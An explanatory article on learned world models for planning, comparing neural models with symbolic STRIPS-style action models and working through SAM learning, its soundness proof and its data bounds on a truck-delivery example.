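# Expressive versus guaranteed learned world models for planning

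## What is a learned world model, and what would make its plans trustworthy?

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Engineers build world models so that a planner, a program that searches for a good course of action, can test actions in the model before a robot or vehicle takes them. A learned world model learns to make these predictions from recorded experience, whereas older systems relied on rules that an expert wrote by hand.

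Learned world models fall into two broad families, neural networks and symbolic action models. Neural networks can represent almost any environment, but normally come without a proof that plans made with them will work. Symbolic action models describe the environment in a small formal language. Some algorithms learn these models in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. These algorithms also come with a proof that, if the real environment fits the language, every plan the model permits will run as predicted.

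The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the narrow sense, used in reinforcement learning, it is a learned rule for predicting the next state together with a predictor of rewards, which is all that planning needs. The broad sense includes any general-purpose simulator, even a video generator.

### Planning, with and without a model

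A state is a description of the environment at one moment. An action changes the state, and a goal is a condition that the final state must meet. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions recorded when an agent carries out a plan, and it serves as data for learning.

Automated planning dates from the 1960s. An early system, STRIPS, planned the actions of the robot Shakey as it pushed boxes through connected rooms, and the simplest planning language is still called STRIPS. According to Arora, Fiorino and colleagues in *A review of learning planning action models* (2018), the obstacle ever since has been writing the model. This takes a specialist, specialists make mistakes, and the work can be impractical for a complicated domain. These difficulties have led to interest in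 learning models from trajectories.

An agent can also act without a model by following a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents many methods that train a policy directly from the rewards an agent collects as it acts. A trained policy is quick to use, but it is tied to the task it was trained on. A model describes the environment, and the planner is given the goal separately, so the same model can be used for a new goal. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) points out that a planner searching in a model can also back up from a dead end and try another branch, whereas an agent learning in the real environment cannot undo a step it has taken.

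Neither planning in a learned model nor learning a policy works best on every task. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared planning in a learned neural model with five policy-learning methods on navigation tasks. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. With good training data, the policies reached the goal in 86 to 100% of trials and the planner in about 80%. When the training data held no trajectory through the door, four of the five policies fell to between 8 and 26% and the planner fell to 34%, while the fifth policy stayed at 100%. The planner's clear advantage was in mazes with layouts absent from the training data. Reversing the sign of its objective also switched it from reaching a place to avoiding it, without retraining.

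The distinction between policy and model is less sharp than this suggests. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained on a box-pushing game without an explicit model seems to form routes internally, evaluate them and drop infeasible ones. But a separate planner cannot use such an internal model, and nobody can check it against a specification. The guarantees below concern models that people can inspect.

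### Two ways to write a model down

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, illustrate symbolic models with a small delivery domain. It has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. The truck is at one of the three locations, and the package is either at a location or on the truck, which makes twelve possible states. There are three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
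|---|---|---|
| Move from x to y | truck at x | truck at y; truck no longer at x |
| Load at x | truck at x; package at x | package on truck; package no longer at x |
| Unload at x | truck at x; package on truck | package at x; package no longer on truck |

This is an action model in the STRIPS style. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before an agent can execute it, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. If s is the set of facts that hold before action a, the next state is s′ = (s \ ¬eff(a)) ∪ eff(a), which removes from s every fact that the effects contradict and then adds the effects. PDDL, the standard language of planning competitions since 1998, contains STRIPS and adds richer features.

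Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. The shortest plan has four steps: Move from A to B, Load at B, Move from B to C, Unload at C. The package travels with the truck during the second Move, although none of Move's effects refer to the package. The fact "package on truck" is true before that Move, and Move does not delete it, so it is still true when the truck reaches C.

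The other notation is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The planner looks for the behaviour with the highest expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. If the truck receives a reward of 1 when the package arrives at C and γ is 0.9, the four-step delivery is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a delivery with two wasted moves is worth about 0.59. An MDP can also describe chance. If Move fails one time in twenty because of traffic, no fixed sequence of actions is certain to work, and the planner has to compute a policy, which specifies an action for each state the truck might reach.

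A deterministic action model amounts to a transition function in which one next state has probability 1. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2011) combined the two notations by learning symbolic rules with random outcomes, using them as the transition function of an MDP, and adding a reward function by hand. The notations differ when an action's preconditions fail. In STRIPS, the action then has no next state. In an MDP, every action must have some next state, so a failed Load must also appear as a transition, for example one that leaves everything unchanged.

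### What a learner can choose from

Every learner searches within a model class, the set of models it may return. In the STRIPS class for the truck, Move can refer to two facts (truck at x, truck at y), and Load and Unload can refer to three each, for a total of eight. Each fact can appear in the action's preconditions as true, as false, or not at all, and has the same three options in the effects. The class therefore contains 3¹⁶ models, about 43 million, including the one in the table above.

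A larger class of models can express more, such as a fuel gauge with numerical values, random breakdowns, or effects that depend on the weather. Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia (2022) explain in *A Comprehensive Framework for Learning Declarative Action Models* that a richer language offers more building blocks and that the number of possible models grows exponentially with them, which makes the search harder. Capacity that the environment does not require also makes overfitting more likely, as Arora and colleagues warn, because the learner has more ways to fit accidents of the data.

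If the class is too small, it may not contain the true model, meaning the unknown rules that the environment actually follows. The assumption that it does is called realisability. It fails, for example, if the real truck stops when its tank is empty and the language has no word for fuel. A learner can sometimes detect this. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) keeps track of every model in the class that agrees with the data, and if none remains, then either the data contain errors or the true model lies outside the class. But this check works only if the data contradict every model in the class. If the drivers who supplied the trajectories always refuelled in time, every recorded Move succeeded, so the fuel-free model still fits and the learner cannot tell that a rule is missing.

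### Four things that people call a guarantee

**Consistency with the data.** A model is consistent with a set of trajectories if, at every recorded step, the action's preconditions held beforehand, its effects held afterwards, and no other fact changed. Methods that minimise total error can handle noisy records, but they don't guarantee consistency. Aineto and colleagues note that such a method may return a model that disagrees with every example.

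Consistency is a weak property for planning. A truck model with exactly correct effects but no preconditions agrees with every recorded Move, Load and Unload. Suppose a planner uses this model, again with the truck at A, the package at B and the goal of having the package at C. It returns a one-step plan, Unload at C. According to the model, the package is then at C, which meets the goal. The package is also still at B, because unchanged facts persist, but the goal does not include any condition on B. On the real truck, the plan fails immediately because the truck is at A and empty.

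More trajectories of the same kind would not help. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, point out that a fact may have been true every time someone used an action without being necessary for it. A learner that sees only successful runs can never rule out that an action has no preconditions. A single failed Unload from an empty truck would rule this model out. Aineto and Scala do use failures, which they produced in their experiments by trying actions at random. Stern and Juba are interested in cases where failure is unacceptable, such as a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient.

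**Soundness.** An action model is sound if every plan it permits can be executed in the real environment and has the predicted result. This can be checked one step at a time, because it is enough that whenever the learned model allows an action in a state, the true model also allows it and leads to the same next state. The truck model without preconditions is consistent but unsound. A model that lets the truck move only with the package on board is sound, since every plan it permits would work, but it contradicts any record of an empty truck moving and cannot send the truck to fetch anything. Aineto and Scala mention the extreme case of a model that is sound but useless because it permits no action in any state.

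"Sound" sometimes refers to a test result. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) draws 500 test states from each of three held-out problems and counts a learned model as sound if every next state it generates from them is also a next state in the original model. Passing is good evidence, but it covers only the sampled states, and the test needs the original model, which a user who has to learn the model does not have.

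**A bound on average prediction error.** Neural world models usually learn by minimising the average gap between predicted and actual next states. Sobal and colleagues' model, for instance, minimises the squared distance between predicted and actual features. A guarantee of this type has the form E[d(M(s, a), s′)] ≤ ε, where M(s, a) is the predicted next state, s′ is the true next state, d is the distance between them, and the average is over the training distribution of states and actions.

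The planner may not choose actions according to that distribution. The truck model without preconditions has zero average error on successful trajectories, even unseen ones, but its one-step delivery plan still fails. Including failed attempts in the records raises the error only in proportion to how often people tried to unload an empty truck, which competent drivers rarely do. Counting mistakes in the model itself has a similar weakness. *TempAMLSI* (2021), which presents a system for learning models of actions with durations, warns that a single missing precondition or effect often leaves a model unable to solve planning problems.

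**Approximate completeness.** A learned model is approximately complete if, with high probability, it can solve all but a small fraction of the solvable problems drawn from the training distribution. The guarantee covers only that distribution, so a model learned from deliveries to C may fail on deliveries to A. Aineto and Scala use "complete" more strictly, for a model that permits every step the true model permits. The truck model without preconditions is complete in that sense, so a complete model can still produce plans that fail.

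### What Juba's guarantee promises

*Action Model Learning Guarantees* (Juba, 2024) combines soundness and approximate completeness in one statement about Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, a family of algorithms that return sound action models. The statement assumes realisability, meaning that some model in the class correctly describes the environment and can be written in at most S symbols. Under this assumption, any plan that is legal in the learned model executes in the environment as predicted.

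The other half concerns how many problems the model can solve. Suppose problems come from a fixed probability distribution, and the expert who supplied the trajectories solves a proportion p* of them. The user picks a tolerated loss ε and a tolerated risk δ. A number of trajectories polynomial in S, 1/ε and 1/δ is then enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model allows a way of acting that solves at least a proportion p* − ε of new problems from the same distribution. With a perfect expert and both tolerances at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the training set yields a model that can solve at least 95% of new problems.

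That success rate refers to success within the learned model, so the half of the guarantee about solving problems would be of little use alone. Soundness ensures that plans that succeed in the model also succeed in the real environment. For the deterministic models of Juba, Le and Stern, soundness holds with no ε or δ. A learner with little data returns a model that permits few plans, but those plans still work.

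"Safe" in the names of these algorithms means "executes as predicted". Juba gives two reasons for choosing the word. The learner works from demonstrations by another agent and so never explores blindly, and in most versions of the guarantee the real states match the predicted states one for one. Neither reason concerns whether the predicted states are good. Suppose location B is a street closed to lorries. The sound truck model permits the Move to B and predicts it correctly, and the truck ends up in the closed street as planned. To prevent this, someone has to give the planner the constraint that the truck must never be at B. Soundness then makes the constraint effective, because a plan that satisfies it in the model also satisfies it on the road. A constraint can only mention facts that the model represents, so if the model has no fact for "children crossing", the planner can't be given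 a constraint about them.

A safety constraint gives less assurance when the learned model lacks soundness. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) imposes a safety constraint on plans in a learned neural model, yet between a fifth and a quarter of the test episodes ended in a violation. Most of these violations followed a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe, at steps where the system had no fallback. The figure therefore does not measure model error alone, and it comes from only two tasks. Still, the constraint applied to the learned model, and no theorem connected that model to the environment.

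Juba's theorem supplies such a connection, but only for environments that fit the chosen language. A richer language would fit more environments but would be harder to learn. Stern and Juba note that theorists believe no efficient algorithm exists for learning some ordinary classes, such as rules that a finite-state machine can compute. How expressive can a planner's language be before we can no longer prove that its plans will work?

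## How can a learner guarantee that every plan it permits will work?

The simplest language with such a proof is plain STRIPS. When the data do not show whether an action needs some condition, the learner cautiously keeps the condition, even if the planner then misses plans that would have worked.

Stern and Juba contrast this with an optimistic method by Walsh and Littman (2008), which assumes that actions have few preconditions and corrects the model when an action fails. Walsh and Littman could bound the number of failures before the planner becomes reliable. Stern and Juba wanted no failures, so their learner had to be pessimistic.

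### What one recorded step shows

Stern and Juba's learner splits each trajectory into transitions (s, a, s′), where s is the state before action a (the pre-state) and s′ is the state after it (the post-state). The actions are grounded, meaning that they name particular objects, as in "Move from A to B".

A literal is a fact or its negation, such as "truck at A" or "truck not at B". A full state contains one or the other for every fact. Juba and colleagues state what a single transition reveals as three rules:

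- Not a precondition: a literal that is false in the pre-state cannot be a precondition, because the action succeeded without it.
- Not an effect: a literal that is false in the post-state cannot be an effect, because effects hold once the action is over.
- Must be an effect: a literal that is false in the pre-state and true in the post-state must be an effect, because nothing else changes facts.

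A model is consistent with the data exactly when it obeys these rules at every transition. Together they confine the true preconditions pre(a) and the true effects eff(a) between two bounds, where ⋂ and ⋃ run over all recorded transitions of a:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

An action's true preconditions may be any subset of the literals that held in every observed pre-state, including none of them. Its true effects include every observed change and possibly other literals that held in every post-state. Stern and Juba's learner lists all of the possible preconditions but only the observed changes as effects. An ordinary planner can then use the model without modification.

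In the paper's truck example, one trajectory shows the truck driving from A to B, picking up a package there, driving on to C and unloading it. From this alone, the learned Move from A to B requires the package to be at B, and the learned Move from B to C requires it to be on the truck. Neither condition is necessary, and the learner deletes them once it sees trajectories where the truck makes these moves with the package elsewhere.

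The main drawback of grounded actions is that the learner treats Move from A to B and Move from A to C as unrelated. With 100 locations, there are 9,900 possible Moves for each truck, and the learner has to see each one before it can permit it. A grounded model also works only for a fixed set of objects. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model for stacking eight blocks, which can't be used to stack nine.

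### Rules that apply to any object

Juba and colleagues removed this limitation with lifted actions, which are written once with parameters and apply to any objects. Move, for example, takes a truck, a starting location x and a destination y. If a Move from A to B makes "truck at B" true, the learner replaces B with y and gets the general effect "truck at y".

Their algorithm, SAM learning, works as follows:

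1. For each action in the trajectories, list as preconditions all the literals that its parameters can form. Leave the effects empty.
2. For each transition of that action, delete every precondition that is false in the pre-state.
3. In the same transition, find every literal that changed from false to true, replace the object names with parameters, and add the result to the effects.
4. When no transitions are left, return the preconditions and effects.

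The initial list contains contradictions such as "truck at x" and "truck not at x", so the model permits nothing at first. The algorithm never needs the "not an effect" rule, because the list of effects starts empty and the algorithm adds only changes it has observed. Its treatment of preconditions closely follows Valiant's 1984 method for learning conjunctions (lists of conditions that must all hold).

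SAM learning never restores a deleted precondition or removes an added effect, so the order of the transitions does not matter, and a correct model stays correct as more data arrive. Juba and colleagues point out that FAMA, an earlier system that searches for any consistent model, can add irrelevant literals or drop correct ones when given more transitions.

The running time of SAM learning is

O( Σ_A |T(A)| × Σ_F Π_t p(A, t)^q(F, t) )

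Here |T(A)| is the number of recorded transitions of action A, p(A, t) is the number of A's parameters of type t, and q(F, t) is the number of places for objects of type t in fact F. The product counts the ways to fill the places in F with A's parameters. Move has one truck parameter and two location parameters, so there are 1 × 2 = 2 ways to fill the fact "truck at location": "truck at x" and "truck at y". The algorithm checks each possibility once per transition.

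The number of places in a fact is an exponent in the running time. An action with ten location parameters can fill a fact with two location places in 100 ways, but a fact with ten such places in ten billion ways. If the number of places has a fixed upper limit, the running time is polynomial and grows in proportion to the number of transitions. Such a limit is realistic for standard benchmarks. In the twelve planning domains that Juba and colleagues tested, no action or fact had more than five parameters. FAMA, by comparison, runs a planner to find its model, which can take exponential time.

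### The truck example, step by step

Juba and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with three trajectories of the delivery truck:

- Empty drive: the truck and the package start at A. The truck moves to B and then to C, leaving the package behind.
- Pickup: the truck and the package start at A. The truck loads the package and moves to B.
- Delivery: the truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck moves to B, loads the package, moves to C and unloads it.

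Move has no package parameter, so its literals can only describe where the truck is. The learner starts with four preconditions: "truck at x", "truck not at x", "truck at y" and "truck not at y". In the first transition of the empty drive, the truck goes from A to B. Beforehand it is at A and not at B, so the learner deletes "truck not at x" and "truck at y". Afterwards it is at B and not at A, so the learner adds "truck at y" and "truck not at x" to the effects. The drive from B to C fits this rule, so the learner changes nothing.

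The learner handles the other actions in the same way. Each row of the table shows what a trajectory adds to the model:

| Trajectory | New action | Preconditions | Effects | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty drive | Move from x to y | truck at x; truck not at y | truck at y; truck not at x | Load, Unload |
| Pickup | Load at x | truck at x; package at x; package not on truck | package on truck; package not at x | Unload |
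| Delivery | Unload at x | truck at x; package on truck; package not at x | package at x; package not on truck | None |

Each action has one more precondition than in the true model. For example, move also requires that the truck is not already at its destination. The extra preconditions are harmless, because a truck at x cannot also be at y, and a package is never both on the truck and at a location.

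With the finished model, the planner solves problems that nobody demonstrated. If the truck is at B, the package is at C, and the goal is to have the package at A, the planner returns Move from B to C, Load at C, Move from C to A, and Unload at A. Only the first of these steps appears in the data. The model also rejects the faulty plan from the previous section, in which an empty truck at A unloads at C, because neither "truck at C" nor "package on truck" holds.

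A grounded learner gets much less from the same trajectories. After the empty drive, it has rules for Move from A to B and Move from B to C, but none for Move from A to C. After all three trajectories, it has seen five of the twelve grounded actions. Even its rule for Move from A to B includes the condition "package not at C", because the package was never at C when the truck made that trip.

The lifted learner cannot impose such a condition, because Move has no package parameter. It generalises quickly because its language rests on two assumptions: the same rule applies to all objects of a type, and an action depends on and changes only facts about its parameters. If a real truck could not leave A while a package was waiting at C, the grounded model would still be sound but the lifted model would not. Giving Move more parameters would relax the second assumption, but the learner would then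 have more literals to rule out. Aineto and Scala added parameters to the actions of four benchmark domains to make learning harder in this way.

### Why every permitted plan works

Write pre and eff for the preconditions and effects that the learner currently lists for an action, and pre* and eff* for the true ones. Juba and colleagues show that two relations hold throughout the algorithm:

pre* ⊆ pre and eff ⊆ eff*

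Both hold at the start, when pre contains every literal and eff contains none. They continue to hold because the learner deletes a precondition only if the action has succeeded without it, and adds an effect only if the action has caused that change.

The learned preconditions include all the true ones, so any state that satisfies the learned preconditions also satisfies the true ones. The real environment therefore allows every action that the model allows.

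The predicted next state must also be correct. Every learned effect is a true effect, so the model never predicts a change that does not happen. But it might fail to predict a change that does happen, because a true effect l may be missing from eff.

Since l is a true effect, it held after every recorded execution of the action. It never changed from false to true, or the learner would have added it to eff, so l was already true in every pre-state. The learner deletes a precondition only when it is false in a pre-state, so l is still in pre, and the model permits the action only in states where l is already true. In those states the missing effect changes nothing, and the prediction is correct.

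Suppose Load also locks the truck's doors, but the doors were already locked in every record. The learner has no evidence of this effect, so it leaves it out and keeps "doors locked" as a precondition. The model then permits Load only when the doors are already locked, and they stay locked, as predicted. If a later record shows Load with the doors unlocked beforehand, the learner deletes the precondition and adds the effect based on that one transition.

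Every permitted step runs as predicted, so every permitted plan does too. Aineto and Scala add that choosing the shortest list of effects doesn't change the predictions. Any two lists that fit the data differ only in literals that the learned preconditions already require.

### Why the learner cannot be less cautious

The model in the last example refuses to load a truck with unlocked doors, although a real truck would allow it. A better algorithm could not safely avoid this. Juba and colleagues prove that SAM's model is at least as strong as any other model that the same trajectories prove safe, where "at least as strong" means that it permits every trajectory the other model permits. In an earlier version of the paper, Juba and colleagues conclude that any other learner must return either an unsafe model or a weaker one. (Strictly, the other model could also be equally strong.)

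Aineto and Scala's version of the proof starts from the fact that any model consistent with the data could be the true one. A provably safe model can therefore permit a transition only if every consistent model permits it. SAM's model is one of these consistent models, so no provably safe model can permit a transition that SAM's model forbids. The safety proof above also holds whichever consistent model is true, so SAM's model permits exactly the transitions that all consistent models permit.

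The theorem concerns what can be proved from the data, and the records don't show whether the truck can be loaded with its doors unlocked. A learner could guess that it can and drop the condition. The resulting model is safe and permits more than SAM's if the guess is right, but otherwise the plan would fail.

More data can make the learner less cautious, but only if they include new successes. A failed Load shows that at least one of its preconditions was false, so it never justifies removing a precondition from the model. Aineto and Scala's algorithm uses failures to narrow down the most optimistic models that fit the data. When the optimistic and pessimistic models coincide, the learner can detect that it has found the true model.

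Stronger assumptions can also make the learner less cautious. If the class contains fewer models, fewer of them will be consistent with the data, and they will share at least as many transitions. This is why the lifted learner permits more than the grounded one. A more expressive language makes the class larger, so even the best possible algorithm has to allow for more possible rules and may have to forbid actions it would otherwise permit.

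### What the proof assumes

Juba and colleagues make five main assumptions:

- Each action has deterministic effects.
- The learner observes every fact in every state correctly.
- An action's preconditions are a list of literals that must all hold, and its effects do not depend on further conditions.
- Each transition carries a label with the action's name and arguments.
- Each parameter of an action refers to a different object.

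They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. Later versions of SAM learning relax some of them, but need more data or computation, or give a weaker guarantee.

When an assumption fails, the basic algorithm may return an unsafe model without warning. Suppose a faulty sensor reports once that the package was not at x when the truck loaded it there. The learner deletes "package at x" from the preconditions of Load and never restores it, so the model lets the truck load packages that are elsewhere.

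Alternative preconditions cause a similar problem. Suppose Load needs either a forklift at the location or a lift on the truck. If some records show only the forklift and others only the truck's lift, each condition is absent from some successful run, so the learner deletes both and permits loading with neither.

Random outcomes can also lead to a wrong model. If Load sometimes leaves the package on the ground, a single success is still enough for the learner to add "package on truck" as an effect. A recorded failure contradicts that effect, but SAM learning does not detect the contradiction because it skips the "not an effect" rule. Aineto and Scala's algorithm applies the rule, so it would find that no deterministic model fits the data.

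The requirement that an action's parameters stand for different objects matters when the learner translates object names into parameters. For example, an action Inspect might take two locations, x and y. If a record shows Inspect with B in both places, after which "B inspected" becomes true, the action may mark x, y or both as inspected. The learner cannot predict what Inspect will do with A and C, so a safe model must forbid that use unless both are already marked. If another record shows Inspect with A as x and C as y, and A was already marked while C stays unmarked, then the action does not mark y, so it must mark x.

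Juba and colleagues built this kind of reasoning into Extended SAM learning. It gives the planner several versions of an uncertain action, each usable only where its result is certain. Learning still takes polynomial time, but the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved effects.

### Why the learner needs action labels

The learner deletes unnecessary preconditions by comparing states in which the same action succeeded. Without action names, it cannot identify which states to compare. Juba observes that any unlabelled data is consistent with a model in which every transition is a separate action that works only in the exact state where it was recorded. A safe learner must allow for this model being true, so in most languages it can only memorise each recorded state and its successor.

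In the truck example, thirty transitions are possible: two Moves from each of the twelve states, three Loads and three Unloads. The lifted learner permits all thirty when it has labels, but a learner that memorises without labels permits only the eight different transitions in the three trajectories. The planner can then at most rearrange pieces of the demonstrated routes.

Missing arguments are easier to handle than missing names. If the label is just "Move" and the truck has gone from A to B, the changed facts show which locations were involved. Juba notes that this works if every parameter appears in some effect and the parameters refer to different objects. For missing names, he suggests assuming a limited number of actions, each with a distinctive effect by which the learner can recognise it. The guarantee would then depend on that assumption as well.

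Most learners receive complete action labels. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) mentions one exception, a method that receives the states but only the names of the actions. Complete action labels can even make up for missing states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, describe a recent result that a learner can recover a lifted STRIPS model from sequences of executable actions alone. Their own algorithms work with fewer arguments, but the learner must still fully observe a selected set of them.

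## How much data does the guarantee need, and which plans are lost?

When a sound model fails, the planner finds no plan even though one exists in the real environment. This does no damage, but the package is not delivered.

Suppose a grounded learner is trained on only one delivery, in which the truck drove from A to B, picked up the package and unloaded it at C. The next day the truck is at A, the package is at C, and the goal is to have the truck at B. A single Move would achieve the goal, but the learned Move from A to B still requires the package to be at B, and no other learned action applies, so the planner finds no plan. A lifted learner solves this problem because its Move has no package parameter. It still fails when a plan needs an action that is missing from its training data. For example, if the data include only the empty drive and the pickup, it has no model of Unload and can't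 produce a plan for any delivery.

### From trajectories to a bound

Juba and colleagues bound how often such refusals happen. They assume a fixed probability distribution over solvable problems. For each training example, a planner that knows the true model solves a problem drawn from this distribution, and the learner receives the trajectory.

A model is ε-adequate if a new trajectory from the same source has at most probability ε of containing a step that the model forbids. An action the learner has never seen counts as forbidden in every state. If a model is sound and ε-adequate, then for at least a proportion 1 − ε of new problems it permits every step of the expert's solution and predicts each state correctly. These problems are therefore solvable in the learned model, though the planner may find a different plan from the expert's.

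The proof that SAM learning probably returns an adequate model has three steps:

1. Pick one particular model that is not ε-adequate. Every trajectory has a chance of more than ε of containing a step that this model forbids. SAM never returns a model that forbids a step in its data, so this model can survive m independent trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Count the candidates. Let N be the number of facts that the actions' parameters can form, added up over all actions. Each fact has three options in the preconditions and three in the effects, so there are 3^(2N) models.
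3. Add up the probabilities. The chance that at least one inadequate model survives is at most the sum of their individual chances (a union bound), or 3^(2N) × e^(−εm).

Setting this sum to at most δ and solving for m gives the theorem:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

With at least m trajectories, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a sound model under which at most a proportion ε of new solvable problems have no plan.

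### The numbers for the truck

Juba and colleagues work out the truck example with ε and δ both at 5%. They count two kinds of fact, "truck at location" and "package on truck". Move, Load and Unload can each form two facts from their parameters (for Move, truck at x and truck at y), so N is 6. Then 12 ln 3 + ln 20 is about 16.18, and dividing by 0.05 gives 324 trajectories.

But their action table also uses a third kind of fact, the package's location. This adds one possible fact each for Load and Unload, which raises N to 8 and matches the class of 3¹⁶ models in the first section. The sum is now 20.57, and the bound is 412 trajectories.

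Lowering the error rate ε takes much more data than increasing confidence by lowering δ, because ε divides the whole expression and δ appears only inside a logarithm. With both at 5%, the bound is 412. Reducing ε to 1% raises it to 2,058, while reducing δ to 0.1% instead raises it only to 490.

The bound counts refusals among solvable problems, but a user who sees a refusal doesn't know whether the problem was solvable. Stern and Juba use Bayes' rule to connect the two. If a proportion μ of all problems is solvable and the model misses a proportion ε of those, the share of refusals that are mistaken is

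εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

With μ at 90% and ε at 5%, the planner solves 85.5% of all problems and refuses 14.5%. Solvable problems account for 4.5 of those 14.5 percentage points, so 31% of the refusals are mistaken. To cut that share to 5%, ε has to fall to about 0.6%, which takes about 3,500 trajectories in the truck domain.

### How the number of objects matters

The lifted bound does not depend on how many trucks, packages or locations there are. The grounded bound in Stern and Juba does:

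m ≥ (2 ln d) × |A|/ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

Here |A| is the number of grounded actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck domain has twelve grounded actions and two variables: the truck's location, which has three values, and the package's position, which has four (the three locations or on the truck). With ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives 7,258 trajectories.

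More locations make the difference much larger:

| Locations | Grounded actions | Grounded bound | Lifted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7,258 | 412 |
| 10 | 110 | about 149,000 | 412 |
| 100 | 10,100 | about 38 million | 412 |

Some of this difference comes from the proofs rather than the learners. The 2017 proof divides its error allowance between actions that never appeared and preconditions that are too strict, and it uses looser estimates. The simpler three-step argument also works for grounded actions, and counting only preconditions tightens it for both learners, since adequacy depends only on them. With three locations, the tightened argument gives 791 trajectories for the grounded learner and 240 for the lifted one, a ratio of about three instead of eighteen. With 100 locations, the grounded learner still needs almost 1.9 million trajectories, while the number for the lifted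 learner is also 240.

### Why one trajectory was enough in practice

Juba and colleagues also tested SAM learning on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. They generated problems of several sizes, solved them with a planner that had the true model, and gave the transitions to the learner one at a time. They stopped when the learned model was equivalent to the true one.

SAM recovered the model from one trajectory in eleven domains and needed two in the twelfth, Parking. The number of transitions it needed ranged from one in a sliding-tile puzzle to 72 in the largest Parking problem. FAMA, the consistency-based learner from the previous section, also recovered every model, but it needed up to four trajectories. On the largest Floortile problem, FAMA needed 52 transitions and SAM needed 16.

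The experiment had a stricter target than the theorem, since it required learning the whole model and not just enough of it to solve 95% of the problems. But the experimenters could compare each learned model with the true one to decide when to stop. A user cannot do this, so has to rely on the bound or some other test. The experimenters also chose only domains where an action's parameters always refer to different objects, as the basic algorithm requires.

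The truck domain shows why the bound is so much higher than these results. Before any legal Move, the truck is at x and not at y, so a second Move can't remove a precondition that the first one left in place. The same is true of Load and Unload. The learner therefore needs to see each action only once, and the delivery trajectory contains all three, so it can learn the complete model from that trajectory alone.

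The theorem must also cover less favorable distributions. Suppose slightly more than 5% of jobs involve unloading. Until the training data includes one of these jobs, the learner produces no plan for any of them and misses the 5% target. It takes 59 trajectories to have a 95% chance of including one. Every sound learner has this limitation, so the worst case requires at least 59 trajectories, and the bound of 412 is at most seven times too high. The competition problems are much more favorable. In eleven domains, a single solution contained every action.

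The remaining slack comes mainly from how the bound counts candidates and observations. The union bound adds up the candidates' chances of surviving as if no two could survive together, although a single transition eliminates most of the 43 million truck models. It also counts each trajectory as one observation, however many transitions it contains.

The steps of one plan depend on each other, so its transitions cannot be counted as independent observations. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which presents a system that invents symbolic predicates for robot planning, gives a bound that accounts for this dependence. The bound treats an episode of n transitions as about n/k observations, where k is a block length, and adds a penalty for the remaining dependence. It also contains the number of candidate models as a factor, so a larger set of predicates requires more transitions.

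A learner without a soundness proof does not necessarily need less data. The neural learner in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* recovered the Gripper domain in every run from 20 transitions per action. In Hanoi, no run was exact with 20 transitions, two of three were with 50, and all three were with 2,000. SAM needed four or five transitions in total for Gripper and three for Hanoi. Transitions were selected differently across the experiments, so only the rough scale is comparable.

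### A second model to interpret refusals

When the sound model has no plan, a more permissive model can sometimes show whether the problem is really unsolvable. Aineto and Scala obtain both models from the same data by tracking the set of all models consistent with it. They call this set the version space, a term from Mitchell's earlier work on machine learning. Their algorithm, VSLAM, stores only the most pessimistic and most optimistic preconditions and effects. Every consistent model lies between these, so the algorithm doesn't have to list millions of models.

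The pessimistic preconditions are the ones SAM learns. Failures determine the optimistic ones. Consider Unload at x after the single delivery:

- At first, the pessimistic list contains "truck at x", "package on truck" and "package not at x". The optimistic list is empty, because a success never proves that a condition is necessary.
- Someone tries to unload at C while the package is at B and the truck is standing empty at A. The attempt fails, so the empty list is wrong. The algorithm extends it with one condition from the pessimistic list that was false at the time. This could be "truck at x" or "package on truck", and the failure does not show which, so the algorithm keeps both as alternatives.
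- A failed Unload from an empty truck at x shows that "truck at x" is not enough. A failed Unload from a loaded truck somewhere else shows that "package on truck" is not enough. The optimistic list now contains both conditions.

For effects, the smallest possible list contains the observed changes, and the largest contains every literal that held in all post-states.

The complete model permits every step that at least one consistent model permits, so it never excludes a plan that would work. Ordinary STRIPS cannot express this model, which needs alternative preconditions and actions with several possible outcomes. For example, before anyone has recorded a failure, the complete model permits the empty truck at A to unload at C. In the only record of Unload, the truck was at the place of unloading afterwards, so "truck at x" might be an effect. One possible outcome is therefore that the truck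 ends up at C.

Nobody should execute such a plan, but the model is useful when it finds none. If the complete model has no plan for a problem, then the real environment has none either. The user can combine the two models as follows:

| Sound model | Complete model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan found | Plan found | The sound model's plan will work |
| No plan exists | Plan found | Unknown; more data may settle it |
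| No plan exists | No plan exists | The problem is unsolvable |

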